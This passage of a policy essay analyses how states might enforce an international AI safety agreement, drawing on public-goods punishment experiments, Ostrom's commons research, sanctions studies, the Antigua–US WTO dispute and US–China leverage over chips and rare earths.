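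The licences hurt more than the matching tariffs did. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a set of expert comments from September 2025, one contributor wrote that a brief cut in magnet exports had threatened to bring the American car industry to heel. Another thought Washington was becoming less willing to expand its semiconductor controls because it feared losing the licences. By then the Trump administration had reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. A third said the belief that China held all the cards was false but had still reshaped the relationship.

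This closely resembles the four-state example, because the sanction that Washington hesitated to use in 2025 is the one an AI safety agreement would probably rely on. But rare earths may not explain the H20 decision, because Nvidia also lobbied for it.

The dispute had not ended by the autumn of 2026. At their September summit, Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months and said they would keep working to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Most of the reductions were for goods such as farm products and holiday decorations. The White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" 17 months after China introduced the licences, so China's reply has lasted far longer than the 145 per cent tariff.

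None of this enforced an agreement. China had broken no AI rule, and it had never accepted the trade rules that Trump wanted to impose. To Beijing, the tariffs looked like unjustified punishment, the kind that most often led to vendettas in Fehl's experiment. China might respond more mildly to a penalty under a treaty it had signed, after inspectors had confirmed a violation. Or it might respond more harshly, because it would have more at stake in AI than in ordinary trade.

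The episode shows that China can answer an economic penalty with one the United States finds hard to bear, in a different market from the one in dispute. No player in these experiments had that option. This retaliation may become less effective with use, because American firms are looking for other sources of rare earths, just as Chinese firms are looking for other sources of chips.

### Could states limit retaliation?

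Experimenters have found or suggested several ways to protect punishers, and most of them are harder to arrange between governments.

Hiding the punisher's identity worked well in the Rennes experiment, although some players guessed who it was and retaliated against whoever had punished the others most. A government can't hide a tariff or an export ban, because firms need published rules to follow. Between two great powers, the target would know who was responsible anyway. Covert sabotage is easier to hide, but the target may then not recognize it as punishment.

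Experimenters can easily prevent retaliation in a laboratory by leaving the option out of the software. States would have to promise not to retaliate, as members do in the MIRI draft, and a punished state would have to keep that promise just after others had accused it of breaking another. A narrower promise may be more realistic. Members could agree to keep a short list of goods, such as rare earths and medicines, out of any dispute, which would make a breach easy to see and rule out the most damaging forms of retaliation.

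A cap on the number of exchanges limits the damage but doesn't restore the deterrent. Nikiforakis allowed a single reply, and cooperation still collapsed. Caps also encourage people to wait. In Rennes and in Fehl's groups, some players saved their heaviest punishment for the last round, when they expected no retaliation. Governments never reach a last round, but a truce's expiry date can work a little like one. China and the United States escalated in October 2025, about a month before their truce was due to expire.

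Joint punishment looks more promising in theory, though none of these experiments tested whether it discourages revenge. If the three punishers in the four-state example agree to split whatever the free rider takes from any one of them, a loss of 9 points becomes 3 each. Each state then gives up 5 points in all to earn 8, and the free rider can no longer break up the coalition by threatening a single state. Allies could similarly share stockpiles with a member that China had cut off from rare earths.

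But they would have to trust one another to pay, and the United States has made that harder by putting tariffs on its allies as well. One ChinaFile contributor noted that many of America's friends now want to depend less on Washington.

Punishment may also provoke less retaliation if the punisher has no stake in the quarrel. Munoz and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, compared identical penalties from a victim and from an unaffected third party. The victim's penalty was 66.3 per cent more likely to provoke retaliation, apparently because people suspected the victim of wanting revenge. But Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) found that many people also retaliate against outsiders who punish them, and that the threat of this makes outsiders much less willing to punish.

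Every state has a stake in dangerous AI. If Washington penalised a Chinese laboratory for breaking the rules, Beijing would very likely see it as an attempt to stay ahead, and Washington would think the same if the roles were reversed. A shared enforcement body might draw less suspicion, provided neither government controlled it.

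## Can a common enforcement body do better, and would states create one?

A state that wants revenge on a common enforcement body has no single punisher to target. In the four-state example, each member pays the body 2 points in advance, and the body can take 24 points from a cheat. If the cheat frightens one other member out of paying, the body still has 6 points, including 2 from the cheat itself, and can take 18. The cheat ends with 24 points, compared with 30 if it had kept the rule. Under peer punishment, scaring off one punisher was enough to make cheating safe. Hiding the punisher or splitting the damage among allies gives similar protection against retaliation, but a common body can act openly, with money it already holds.

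Because the body collects dues every round, it can also punish members that leave enforcement to others. If a state withholds its 2 points, the body can spend 1 of its remaining 6 to take 3 from that state, which is more than the state saved.

The main experiments on common bodies did not test the argument about revenge, because players could not retaliate. The argument about dues has better support.

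### Choosing to live under penalties

In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose whether to be subject to penalties. The participants played in sets of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group that allowed punishment and rewards or a group that allowed neither. Each group had its own common fund, with a multiplier of 1.6. Players avoided the group with penalties at first, then gradually moved into it. By the last round, 93 per cent were in it, giving 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, while the few in the other group gave 3.2. The players under penalties also earned more, 51.4 tokens against 41.9.

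Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result held up fully in five. In Oxford and Warsaw the extra earnings were small enough to be due to chance, and in Oxford only 64 per cent of people had chosen penalties by the end.

Players in these games punished one another, so they were accepting enforceable rules, which is a smaller step than creating an enforcement body. They also had more reason to join than states would, because anyone who stayed out of the group with penalties got nothing from its fund, whereas a state that stays out of an AI safety agreement still benefits from the safer world the agreement creates.

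Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, compared peer punishment with a common body. Players in groups of five could sit out a round for a guaranteed €0.40, or take part and decide whether to put €0.50 into a fund that was multiplied by 3.1. Before they saw what anyone had contributed, they could pay €0.50 towards a "police", which took €1 from each non-contributor for every player who had paid. After seeing the contributions, they could also punish non-contributors individually, paying €0.50 for each one they fined €1.

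For ten rounds the fines applied only to people who hadn't contributed, and players made little use of peer punishment or the police. Then the rules changed so that people who contributed but didn't punish faced the same fine as those who hadn't contributed. Peer punishment dropped almost to zero, and in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, most of the group paid for the police.

This arrangement was very stable, but players earned little under it. Five players who all contribute and spend nothing on punishment earn €1.05 each per round. If all five also pay for the police, they earn €0.55, only 15 cents more than they would by sitting out. But a player who stopped paying alone would be fined €1 for each of the other four, so leaving would lose them money. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately set the price of the police high to learn whether players would choose stability over higher earnings.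 An AI inspectorate would almost certainly be cheaper relative to what it protects, so the experiment doesn't predict how large the loss would be. The more important finding is that players supported the common body in large numbers only when it could fine those who didn't pay for it. An AI safety agreement with voluntary dues would therefore probably end up short of money.

### Three founders and a free rider

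Traulsen's players could fund an existing police force, but states would have to set one up, and any of them could refuse. Suppose each founder pays a fee of 2 points and the body can fine only its own members, since a state that never signed has not accepted its authority. Members contribute all 20 of their points and outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members of the body | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
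|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | none |
| 3 | 22 | 44 |
| 2 | 14 | 36 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

Two states would not create the body, because they would do better with no agreement. Three would, because each would get 22 as a member, compared with 20 under no agreement. The fourth would then stay out, because it would get 44 by staying out and 30 by joining. Each of the four would prefer to be the one that stays out. Barrett's treaty model also stopped at three members, for much the same reason.

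Three states might refuse to form an enforcement body if a fourth could benefit without joining. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested a similar choice with 44 people in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, players first said whether they wanted to join a body whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers then voted, and the body formed only if all of them agreed. Outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked. After the body's total cost of 2 points, three members got about 23.3 points each, while the outsider got 44.

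When three players volunteered, they founded the body only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent overall and 94 per cent in the last five rounds when all four volunteered. Players who cared only about their own points would have agreed to found it in both cases.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a sense of fairness. If three players found the body, each gains 3.3 points but finishes 20.7 points behind the outsider. A player who minds each point of that gap as much as losing a sixth of a point will vote no. Players may also refuse strategically, because turning down a three-member body gives the fourth player a reason to join next time. The two motives are hard to tell apart here, and both favor a body that includes everyone. Most of the bodies that players founded had all four as members.

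The chance to found a body still helped. With that option, contributions averaged 10.6 points and groups captured 51 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 5.0 points and 25 per cent without it. But in more than half the rounds no body existed, because someone had not volunteered or had voted no. In a second version, where contributions returned more, players who failed to found a body gave 8.5 points on average, while players who never had the option gave 12.4. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, failed negotiations can leave a group worse off than no negotiations, and governments should consider this before they open talks they don't expect to finish.

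A body that left out the United States or China would therefore struggle to find founders, even among countries that would gain from it. Treaty drafters can formalize the refusal to proceed without key states by providing that an agreement takes effect only when certain named states have joined. This removes the outsider's advantage but gives each named state a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 such states and has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it.

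If only the United States and China were involved, the problem of getting states to create the body would nearly disappear. Neither could stay out and benefit from the other's membership, because a body with one member would be pointless. With the same multiplier and a fee of 2, each gets 30 points if both join and 20 if either refuses. But half of the body's money would come from whichever state it had to punish, so it would need to collect dues in advance.

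### When the body can reach outsiders

The founding problem also changes if the body can fine states that never paid for it. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) models this case with simulated players who copy whatever strategy earns most. In groups of five, a contribution costs a player 1 point and gives the others 3 in total. Supporting the body costs 0.7 points, and one supporter is enough to set it up.

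The model settles into a mixture of two types. Supporters fund the body and contribute. Opportunists do not fund it and contribute only when they see that one exists. A supporter earns 3 − 1 − 0.7, or 1.3 points, every time. An opportunist earns 2 points if at least one of the other four players is a supporter and nothing otherwise. The two do equally well when that chance is 65 per cent, which happens when about 23 per cent of players are supporters. Nearly three quarters of groups then have a working body, although most members of those groups are opportunists.

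By the same logic, one state in the four-state example could contribute all 8 points itself. It would end with 24 points and the others with 32 each, but it would still be better off than with no agreement. A great power that feared AI enough might accept that.

The result depends on everyone being able to see the enforcement body. When García and Traulsen hid it in their simulations, players could not adjust their behaviour to it, some set up a rival body that fined players for contributing, and cooperation fell. The equivalent for AI would be a bloc of states that penalised countries for joining a safety agreement.

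The body's reach matters just as much. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) models cheats who do damage over a wide area and a common body that can fine only those close to its members. Members pay the same dues however few cheats the body can reach, so a short reach makes it poor value. Deterrence also fails suddenly as reach shrinks. In the four-state example, a cheat gains 12 points and faces a fine of 24. If the body can reach 55 per cent of violations, the expected fine is 13.2, which is enough to deter cheating. At 45 per cent it is 10.8, and every state has a reason to cheat while still paying its dues. For a middling reach, Bodnar and Salathé found that peer punishment did better than a common body, because peer punishers spend money only on cheats they can reach. An AI inspectorate that could enter only registered data centres might fall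 in that range, so its members would be unwise to give up their own sanctions too early.

### Enforcers with something to gain

A state that paid for the whole body would expect to run it, and it might also profit from the penalties. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that profiting from punishment harmed cooperation, although simple economics suggests that it should help because a well-paid enforcer has more reason to do the job.

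In their basic game, one player gets $20 and either keeps it all or splits it evenly with a stranger. A third player, who has no stake in the split, can then take $5 or $10 from the first. Some of these punishers got a small bonus each time they took money, and the first player knew about the bonus. The share of people who split the money was 58 per cent with no punisher, 59 per cent with an unpaid punisher and 49 per cent with a paid one.

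Over several rounds, paid punishers fined 72 per cent of people who kept everything, while unpaid punishers fined 51 per cent. Paid punishers also fined more of the people who had shared, 23 per cent against 8 per cent. At those rates and with a $10 fine, sharing cost a person about $5.10 under a paid punisher and $5.70 under an unpaid one, so paid punishers made selfishness slightly less profitable. People still shared less under paid punishers, and their sharing dropped in the first round with one, before that punisher had done anything to them.

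Alam and Rai think that paying punishers makes their fines less clear as a signal. A target fined by someone with nothing to gain can infer that it broke a rule, but a target fined by someone on commission may conclude only that the punisher wanted the money. To test this, they had a computer play a punisher that always fined selfish players and never fined fair ones. Sharing rose over eight rounds whether or not the punisher was paid, but it stayed lower when the punisher was paid. Payment did far less damage only when the instructions said that punishers could fine nobody except players who kept everything.

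In these four experiments, 3,099 people made the sharing decision, and the harm from paid punishers was clear in the combined results. Alam and Rai also found the basic effect in a public goods game. All participants were Americans playing for small sums or lottery chances, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

People don't foresee that a paid punisher can leave them with less money. When Alam and Rai let the players who stood to receive the money choose, 42.5 per cent asked for a paid punisher, more than chose either an unpaid punisher or no punisher. Those who chose a paid and severe punisher could expect to receive nearly 20 per cent less than with no punisher.

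The small tariff in Nordhaus's climate club leaves members slightly richer each time they penalise an outsider. This profit makes them willing to punish, but it also gives outsiders a reason to suspect that members would impose the tariff even on a country that cooperated.

### Punishing to get ahead

Even an enforcer who earns no bonus can have a selfish motive, because punishment can weaken a rival. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, looked for this motive in 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. In six short games, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing, and the participant could pay to reduce that player's money. The games varied who ended up richer, whether the thief chose to steal, and how much money a punishment took away, so that each motive would lead to a different pattern of decisions.

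The most common pattern, seen in over 40 per cent of people, was never to punish. Those who did punish mostly seemed to want to even out the money. Only six of the 2,010 people exactly matched either of the two patterns that fit a wish to come out ahead of others. About two fifths matched no pattern, so the true number with that motive is probably higher, but it was clearly unusual among strangers playing for small sums.

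Players can use punishment to compete, rather than to enforce cooperation, when their payoffs depend on rank. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) had 80 people play a public goods game in which the final ranking fixed everyone's payment and the winner got much more than the rest. Players could see each other's earnings so far. Contributions fell over five rounds without punishment and didn't recover in the five rounds with it, as they do in the usual game. How much people had contributed made no measurable difference to how much punishment they gave or received. Towards the end, players who had fallen behind in earnings punished the most. The study had no comparison group with ordinary payments, so we can't tell exactly how much of this came from the ranking.

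Competition over AI looks more like the ranked game than the one with strangers. Suppose the United States enforced an AI safety agreement and shut down a Chinese laboratory for training a model above the limit. The laboratory's customers would need another supplier and might well turn to an American one. Chinese officials would have to guess whether the laboratory was penalized for a violation or for being a competitor. Alam and Rai's players made that guess before anyone had treated them unfairly. If governments reason the same way, Beijing would become less willing to hold back as soon as it learned who the enforcer was, even if Washington never abused the position. A Chinese enforcer would raise the same doubts in Washington, and either country as enforcer would raise them in a smaller country with its own AI firms.

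The experiments suggest that an enforcer should have narrow powers. An enforcer that can act only after someone else has confirmed a violation has fewer chances to punish for profit, and the target knows this. In a working paper on groups that choose their own institutions, Fehr reports that antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who contribute as much as the punisher or more, almost vanished when judges made the decisions. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets any member take the most serious measures based on "credible evidence" that the member has judged for itself. That may be unavoidable in an emergency, but a state could also use the clause to protect its lead.

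### Villages that police themselves

Some enforcers have profited from fines for centuries without ruining cooperation. In the Swiss village of Törbel, where farmers share mountain pastures, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of the money. In some Japanese villages, guards could demand saké from people they caught cutting wood or grass out of season. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described these arrangements in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*.

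These enforcers seem to have kept people's trust because they had little opportunity to cheat. A Törbel farmer was allowed to send only as many cows up the mountain as he could feed through the winter, and his neighbours could count the cows in both seasons. The villagers also chose the official. Ostrom found that the systems that lasted longest generally had monitors who used the resource themselves or answered to those who did. On some irrigation canals, the next farmer in line was already waiting for the water, so watching the one before him took no extra effort.

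Penalties in these places usually started small and grew with repeated or serious offences, a practice Ostrom called graduated sanctions. With a light first fine, the offender learns that others have noticed, and everyone else learns that the rule is still enforced. If the breach was a mistake or the result of a bad year, the offender has little cause for resentment and stays in the system. The same approach makes sense for late reports or sloppy testing by an AI company. It works poorly where one violation could bring a decisive lead, because there may be no second offence to punish more heavily.

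Outside control of shared resources often did worse than the users' own rules. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reviewed field studies from several continents and found that many governments had taken over forests and fisheries without the money or staff to monitor them. Villagers' own limits on use lost their legal force and nothing effective replaced them, so nominally public resources became open to anyone. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers' canals of mud, rock and sticks produced better harvests than modern concrete canals run by national agencies. An AI enforcement body with a broad mandate and few inspectors could do similar damage if its existence led governments to relax their own supervision.

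Ostrom also studied the question in a laboratory experiment with Walker and Gardner, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Players drew on a shared resource that returned less the more they took from it together. Some groups could talk and make agreements but not enforce them. Others could fine one another but not talk. A third set talked once and could then use penalties.

Agreements alone worked far better than the standard theory predicts, especially when players could keep talking. Fines alone reduced overuse, but the fees and fines exceeded the gain, so players ended up with less than they would have had without penalties. Groups that talked, agreed on a plan and voted for their own penalties did best, keeping around 90 per cent of the possible earnings after paying for punishment. Groups that made a plan but voted against penalties got little more than half. The players who voted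 for penalties may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the vote may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern is consistent with Alsobay's finding that communication did more than any other feature to make punishment worthwhile.

Much of this may not apply between states. The long-lasting cases in Ostrom's 1990 book each lay within a single country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended on each resource. Those people lived close together, expected their children to use the same pasture or canal, and could see most violations themselves. Ostrom noted that successful groups tend to admit only people of this kind. These groups also usually lived under a government, so a farmer who thought a fine unjust could go to court, and one who responded with violence would face the police. The villages could rely on light penalties partly because a stronger authority stood behind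 them. The United States and China have no such authority above them, and either could veto action by the UN Security Council.

For resources too large for any one community to manage, Ostrom recommended overlapping layers of authority. Local groups would make and enforce most rules, while larger bodies would settle disputes, gather scientific knowledge and check how the local groups perform. In a similar system for AI, national regulators would police their own companies, and a small international body would audit the regulators. Neither American nor Chinese laboratories would then have to accept an enforcer from the other country. This system would work well against a company that hid a training run from its own government, but it would hardly work at all if the government had ordered the run.

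## Who can punish whom when power is unequal

A national regulator can close a company that hides a training run, but very few governments can do anything comparable to another government. So far, every state in the four-state example has taken 3 points from a cheat for each point it spends. Suppose instead that one strong state takes 6 per point spent, while the three weak states take only 1. Cheating still earns 12 points, so punishers must take more than 12 to deter it.

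| Who cheats | Who punishes | What each punisher must spend | What each punisher ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state, when all are equal | The other three | Just over 1.3 | Just under 22.7 |
| A weak state | The strong state, alone | Just over 2 | Just under 22 |
| The strong state | The three weak states together | Just over 4 | Just under 20 |

The strong state can punish alone, so it doesn't matter that the others leave the punishing to it. It also has good reason to punish, because getting a weak cheat to cooperate again earns it 8 points in the next round.

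If the three weak states punish the strong one, each ends with less than the 20 points it would have had without any agreement. They might accept that for a round, since each would earn 32 instead of 24 once the strong state complied. But the strong state can retaliate by spending 1 point on each weak state to take 6 from it. Each weak state would then have given up more than 10 points to regain 8.

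The strong state can keep its own 20 points, force the three weak states to contribute, and end with 44 points while they get 24 each. The weak states can always stop contributing, but if all three do, each gets only 20, so they are better off letting the strong state cheat. They may well accept a rule that binds only them. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a partial precedent, because it lets five members keep nuclear weapons that the rest have promised not to acquire.

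### Strong players in the laboratory

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) tested whether people with more power behave this way by giving one player in each group of four a more powerful punishment than the other three had. It compared four versions with different gaps in power against groups of equals. Groups with a strong player might cooperate more, because that player could enforce cooperation alone, or less, because that player had less to fear from the others and the group depended on one person's willingness to punish.

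Unequal groups cooperated about as well, and as efficiently, as equal groups with the same average power. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and still earned more, so they must have lost less to other people's punishment. But players never learned who had punished them, so nobody could retaliate.

Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) allowed retaliation in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, where 120 people in London played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. When both players cooperated, each earned 1 unit. When one cheated a cooperator, the cheater earned 3 and the cooperator lost 2. Each player could then give up 1 unit to punish the partner, who lost 1 unit if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Players could also sit out a round, so weak players could escape bullying.

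| Share of occasions on which players did this | Weak, facing weak | Weak, facing strong | Strong, facing strong | Strong, facing weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Cooperated, then punished a partner who cheated | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Cheated, then punished a partner who also cheated | 7% | 11% | 23% | 27% |
| Retaliated after being punished for cheating | 0% | 21% | 24% | 0% |
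| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |

Strong and weak players both cooperated more when their partner was strong, and two strong players cooperated most of all. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, which can each do the other serious harm. Less encouragingly, strong players cheated more when their partner was weak, and fairly often punished a partner for cheating when they had just cheated themselves.

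Weak players retaliated about as often as strong players did, although Bone and colleagues had expected them to accept punishment from strong players. Players had only 107 opportunities to retaliate, however. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, perhaps because the punishment hurt so little. Punishment did no measurable good. Cheats were most likely to return to cooperation when their partner kept cooperating, and punishing them as well did not help. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, a follow-up by Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), found the same when players could choose how much to cooperate.

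Power seems to help more in larger groups. Groups with one stronger member tend to leave punishment to that member, even if the member loses money by it, and they cooperate more efficiently than groups of equals. But the benefit depends on the strongest member's character. Hoeft and Mill (2024) gave one randomly chosen member of a four-player group the sole power to punish, and found a lot of abuse. More power led to more abuse over time. Letting the others see what the punisher had contributed reduced abuse only when the punisher was very powerful.

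Other experimenters gave one player the right to replace a partner after every ten rounds, which resembles the power of a state that can cut others off from chips. Cooperation generally rose. But almost half of the players with this right extorted their partners, making them cooperate while cooperating less themselves.

In *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), participants agreed that it was wrong for a powerful player to contribute little and force others to contribute more, but those who had by chance been treated this way judged it less harshly than those who had not. Some weak states might therefore tolerate a lopsided AI safety agreement for longer than its critics would expect. But in the mathematical model in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (2025), unequal power undermined reciprocity, on which many agreements without a strong enforcer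 rely.

Punishment may not work any better when one great power would restrain its AI whatever other countries did. Olson called groups with such a member privileged. In an experiment with privileged groups, one member gained from contributing whatever the others did. These groups contributed more than ordinary ones when nobody could punish. Once players could punish, the difference disappeared and inequality within the privileged groups grew.

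### How often sanctions between states succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known count of economic sanctions. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and separately from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 cases, or 34 per cent.

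| What the sanctioning state wanted | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 31% |
| A weaker military | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| An end to a military adventure | 19 | 21% |

A demand to stop building more powerful AI would probably belong in one of the rows near 30 per cent, while a demand for a missing safety report might belong in the first row.

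An earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted 40 successes in 115 cases. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. He thought that force or the threat of force had settled 18, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that the evidence in three was unclear. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions worked alone, while she and her colleagues had asked whether they helped. Her question is more useful for an AI safety agreement, because governments would rarely use sanctions in isolation. The MIRI draft, for example, puts them one step before military force.

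Gabriel Felbermayr, Yoto Yotov and colleagues published the much larger Global Sanctions Database in 2020, with 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. The success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. The database relies largely on what governments said about their own sanctions, and a government that has just lifted sanctions has a motive to say that they worked.

These rates mostly describe large economies sanctioning small ones. In most of Hufbauer's cases, the sanctioning state's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's. Sanctions succeeded only about a third of the time under those conditions, which is a bad sign for sanctions between two very large economies. There are too few cases of small states sanctioning large ones to give a meaningful rate.

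Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) gives another reason to expect fewer concessions from rivals. A government that expects more disputes with the sanctioning state will resist a demand that an ally would accept, because conceding now weakens it in the next dispute. States therefore use sanctions most readily against rivals, who concede the least. Most of these sanctions demanded something the target had never promised, so a penalty for breaking a treaty might work better. Lists of past sanctions also leave out threats that worked.

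### Antigua against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a country of fewer than 100,000 people, won a World Trade Organization (WTO) judgment against the United States and permission to punish it. Antigua licensed online betting companies that served American customers, and in 2003 it complained to the WTO that the United States was blocking them after promising to open its market in gambling services. The United States argued that it was protecting public morals. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that defence in principle, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied its laws equally to foreign and American firms taking remote bets on horse races. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and a second panel found in 2007 that it had not.

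The WTO allows a state that wins a dispute to withdraw benefits worth as much as its loss. According to the Taipei Times (2007), Antigua claimed $3.44 billion a year, while the United States put the damage at $500,000. The arbitrators decided on $21 million a year, about 7 cents for each American.

The arbitrators also had to decide how Antigua could impose the penalty. Their decision, the WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2007), considers the usual method of restricting trade of the same kind, in this case services. Antigua bought roughly $100 million of services a year from the United States, so a restriction worth $21 million was possible in theory. But Antiguans would have paid more for insurance, transport and telephone calls, and the United States would hardly have noticed. In the terms of the game, Antigua would have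 spent more than a point for each point it took. The arbitrators therefore let it stop protecting American copyrights, trademarks and patents, a far cheaper penalty to impose because copying a film costs almost nothing.

WTO members gave Antigua final permission to retaliate in January 2013. American officials warned that "government-authorized piracy" would scare off investors and spoil the chances of a settlement. Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) found that Antigua was still talking tough without directly threatening to use its new right. Caribbean National Weekly's *Antigua says no settlement in sight for longstanding dispute with the US* cites an estimate by Antigua's ambassador that the country had lost $315 million by 2018, equal to 15 years of the award and more than a quarter of Antigua's annual output. Antigua had sought a settlement instead of retaliating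 and had received no payment. *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026.

The United States did compensate larger partners. In 2007 it began to withdraw its promise on gambling, and offered the European Union, Japan and Canada better access to other American markets in exchange. Brazil, whose economy is much larger than Antigua's, also did better. After it won a WTO case over American cotton subsidies and published a list of goods and patents it would target in retaliation, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers.

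The WTO matches a penalty to the victim's loss, which explains part of Antigua's failure. A small country can therefore impose only a small penalty, however much the offender gains by cheating. An AI safety agreement would need penalties in proportion to the offender's gain. A powerful state can also disable the court. In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of judges for the WTO's appeals body for the hundredth time, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported.

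### Who holds which lever over AI

China is no Antigua, and each of the two leading powers controls things that the other needs.

| Lever | Who controls it | How the target can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | US firms design most of them, and Taiwan makes them | Chinese chips, smuggling, renting chips abroad |
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Older machines, Chinese toolmakers |
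| High-speed memory for AI chips | South Korea and the United States | Chinese memory makers |
| Rare earths and magnets | China | New mines and refineries elsewhere, stockpiles |
| Gallium, used in some specialised chips | China | Recycling, new production elsewhere |

China Focus applies William Norris's account of economic pressure to the rivalry between the United States and China. Norris gives three conditions for such pressure to work. The state applying it must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere for a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to concede. The first condition is doubtful here, because Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers have earned more in China than at home, and China supplies about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths. The third depends on what the agreement demands.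 Beijing could probably stop one illegal training run to end a penalty, but it would not accept permanent inferiority.

The United States has also weakened its own control over chips. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it allowed sales of the better H200 chip for 25 per cent. A government that takes a share of the sales loses income when it stops them. Beijing may also conclude that Washington restricts chips to make money. Suspicion of that motive did much damage when Alam and Rai paid their punishers.

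Washington can't control the chip supply alone. Bauerle Danzman notes that nearly 30 per cent of the sales of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, go to Chinese customers. She asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up business for a policy that Washington undermines with its own deals. In March 2026 Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain because it would not let American forces use joint bases to strike Iran. Allies that fear similar treatment have less reason to become more dependent on American technology.

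### What chip controls have done to Chinese laboratories

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

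The gap is small partly because Chinese firms could rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Nobody has imposed a complete cut-off, so the gap doesn't prove that one would fail. Washington added limits in November 2026 to try to close the rental route. From 19 November, they require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

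Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If that halved its rate of progress while the leading American firms maintained theirs, it would fall another six months behind each year, and a three-month gap would grow to nine months after one year. A company might not survive that delay, but a government would have time to find other chips and could give its remaining ones to its most important project.

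A slowdown that large would still be a substantial penalty in an AI safety agreement. But Washington has already imposed the limits, so it could only offer to lift them, as in Goldstein and Salib's throttling proposal.

### Does a lever weaken each time a state uses it?

Suppose that a country that cheats loses 24 points the first time its chip supply is cut off, and that after each cut-off it finds substitutes for a third of what it still has to import. It would lose 16 points the second time and less than 11 the third. Cheating gains it 12 points, so the threat of a third cut-off would not deter it.

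Rare earths suggest that the decline can be much slower. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, China held back shipments to Japan. Japan paid for new supplies from Australia, used less, and cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over roughly the next decade. Yet when China introduced export licences in 2025, American carmakers were soon short of magnets. Refining is hard to set up elsewhere, and the United States had done much less than Japan to prepare.

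Companies rarely replace a supplier completely if they can spread the risk. China Focus cites a study of Japanese multinationals in China between 2012 and 2022, in which 81 per cent took some step to reduce their dependence but only about a fifth pulled out. Tariffs had a similar effect on American imports. China's share fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept growing as firms bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan.

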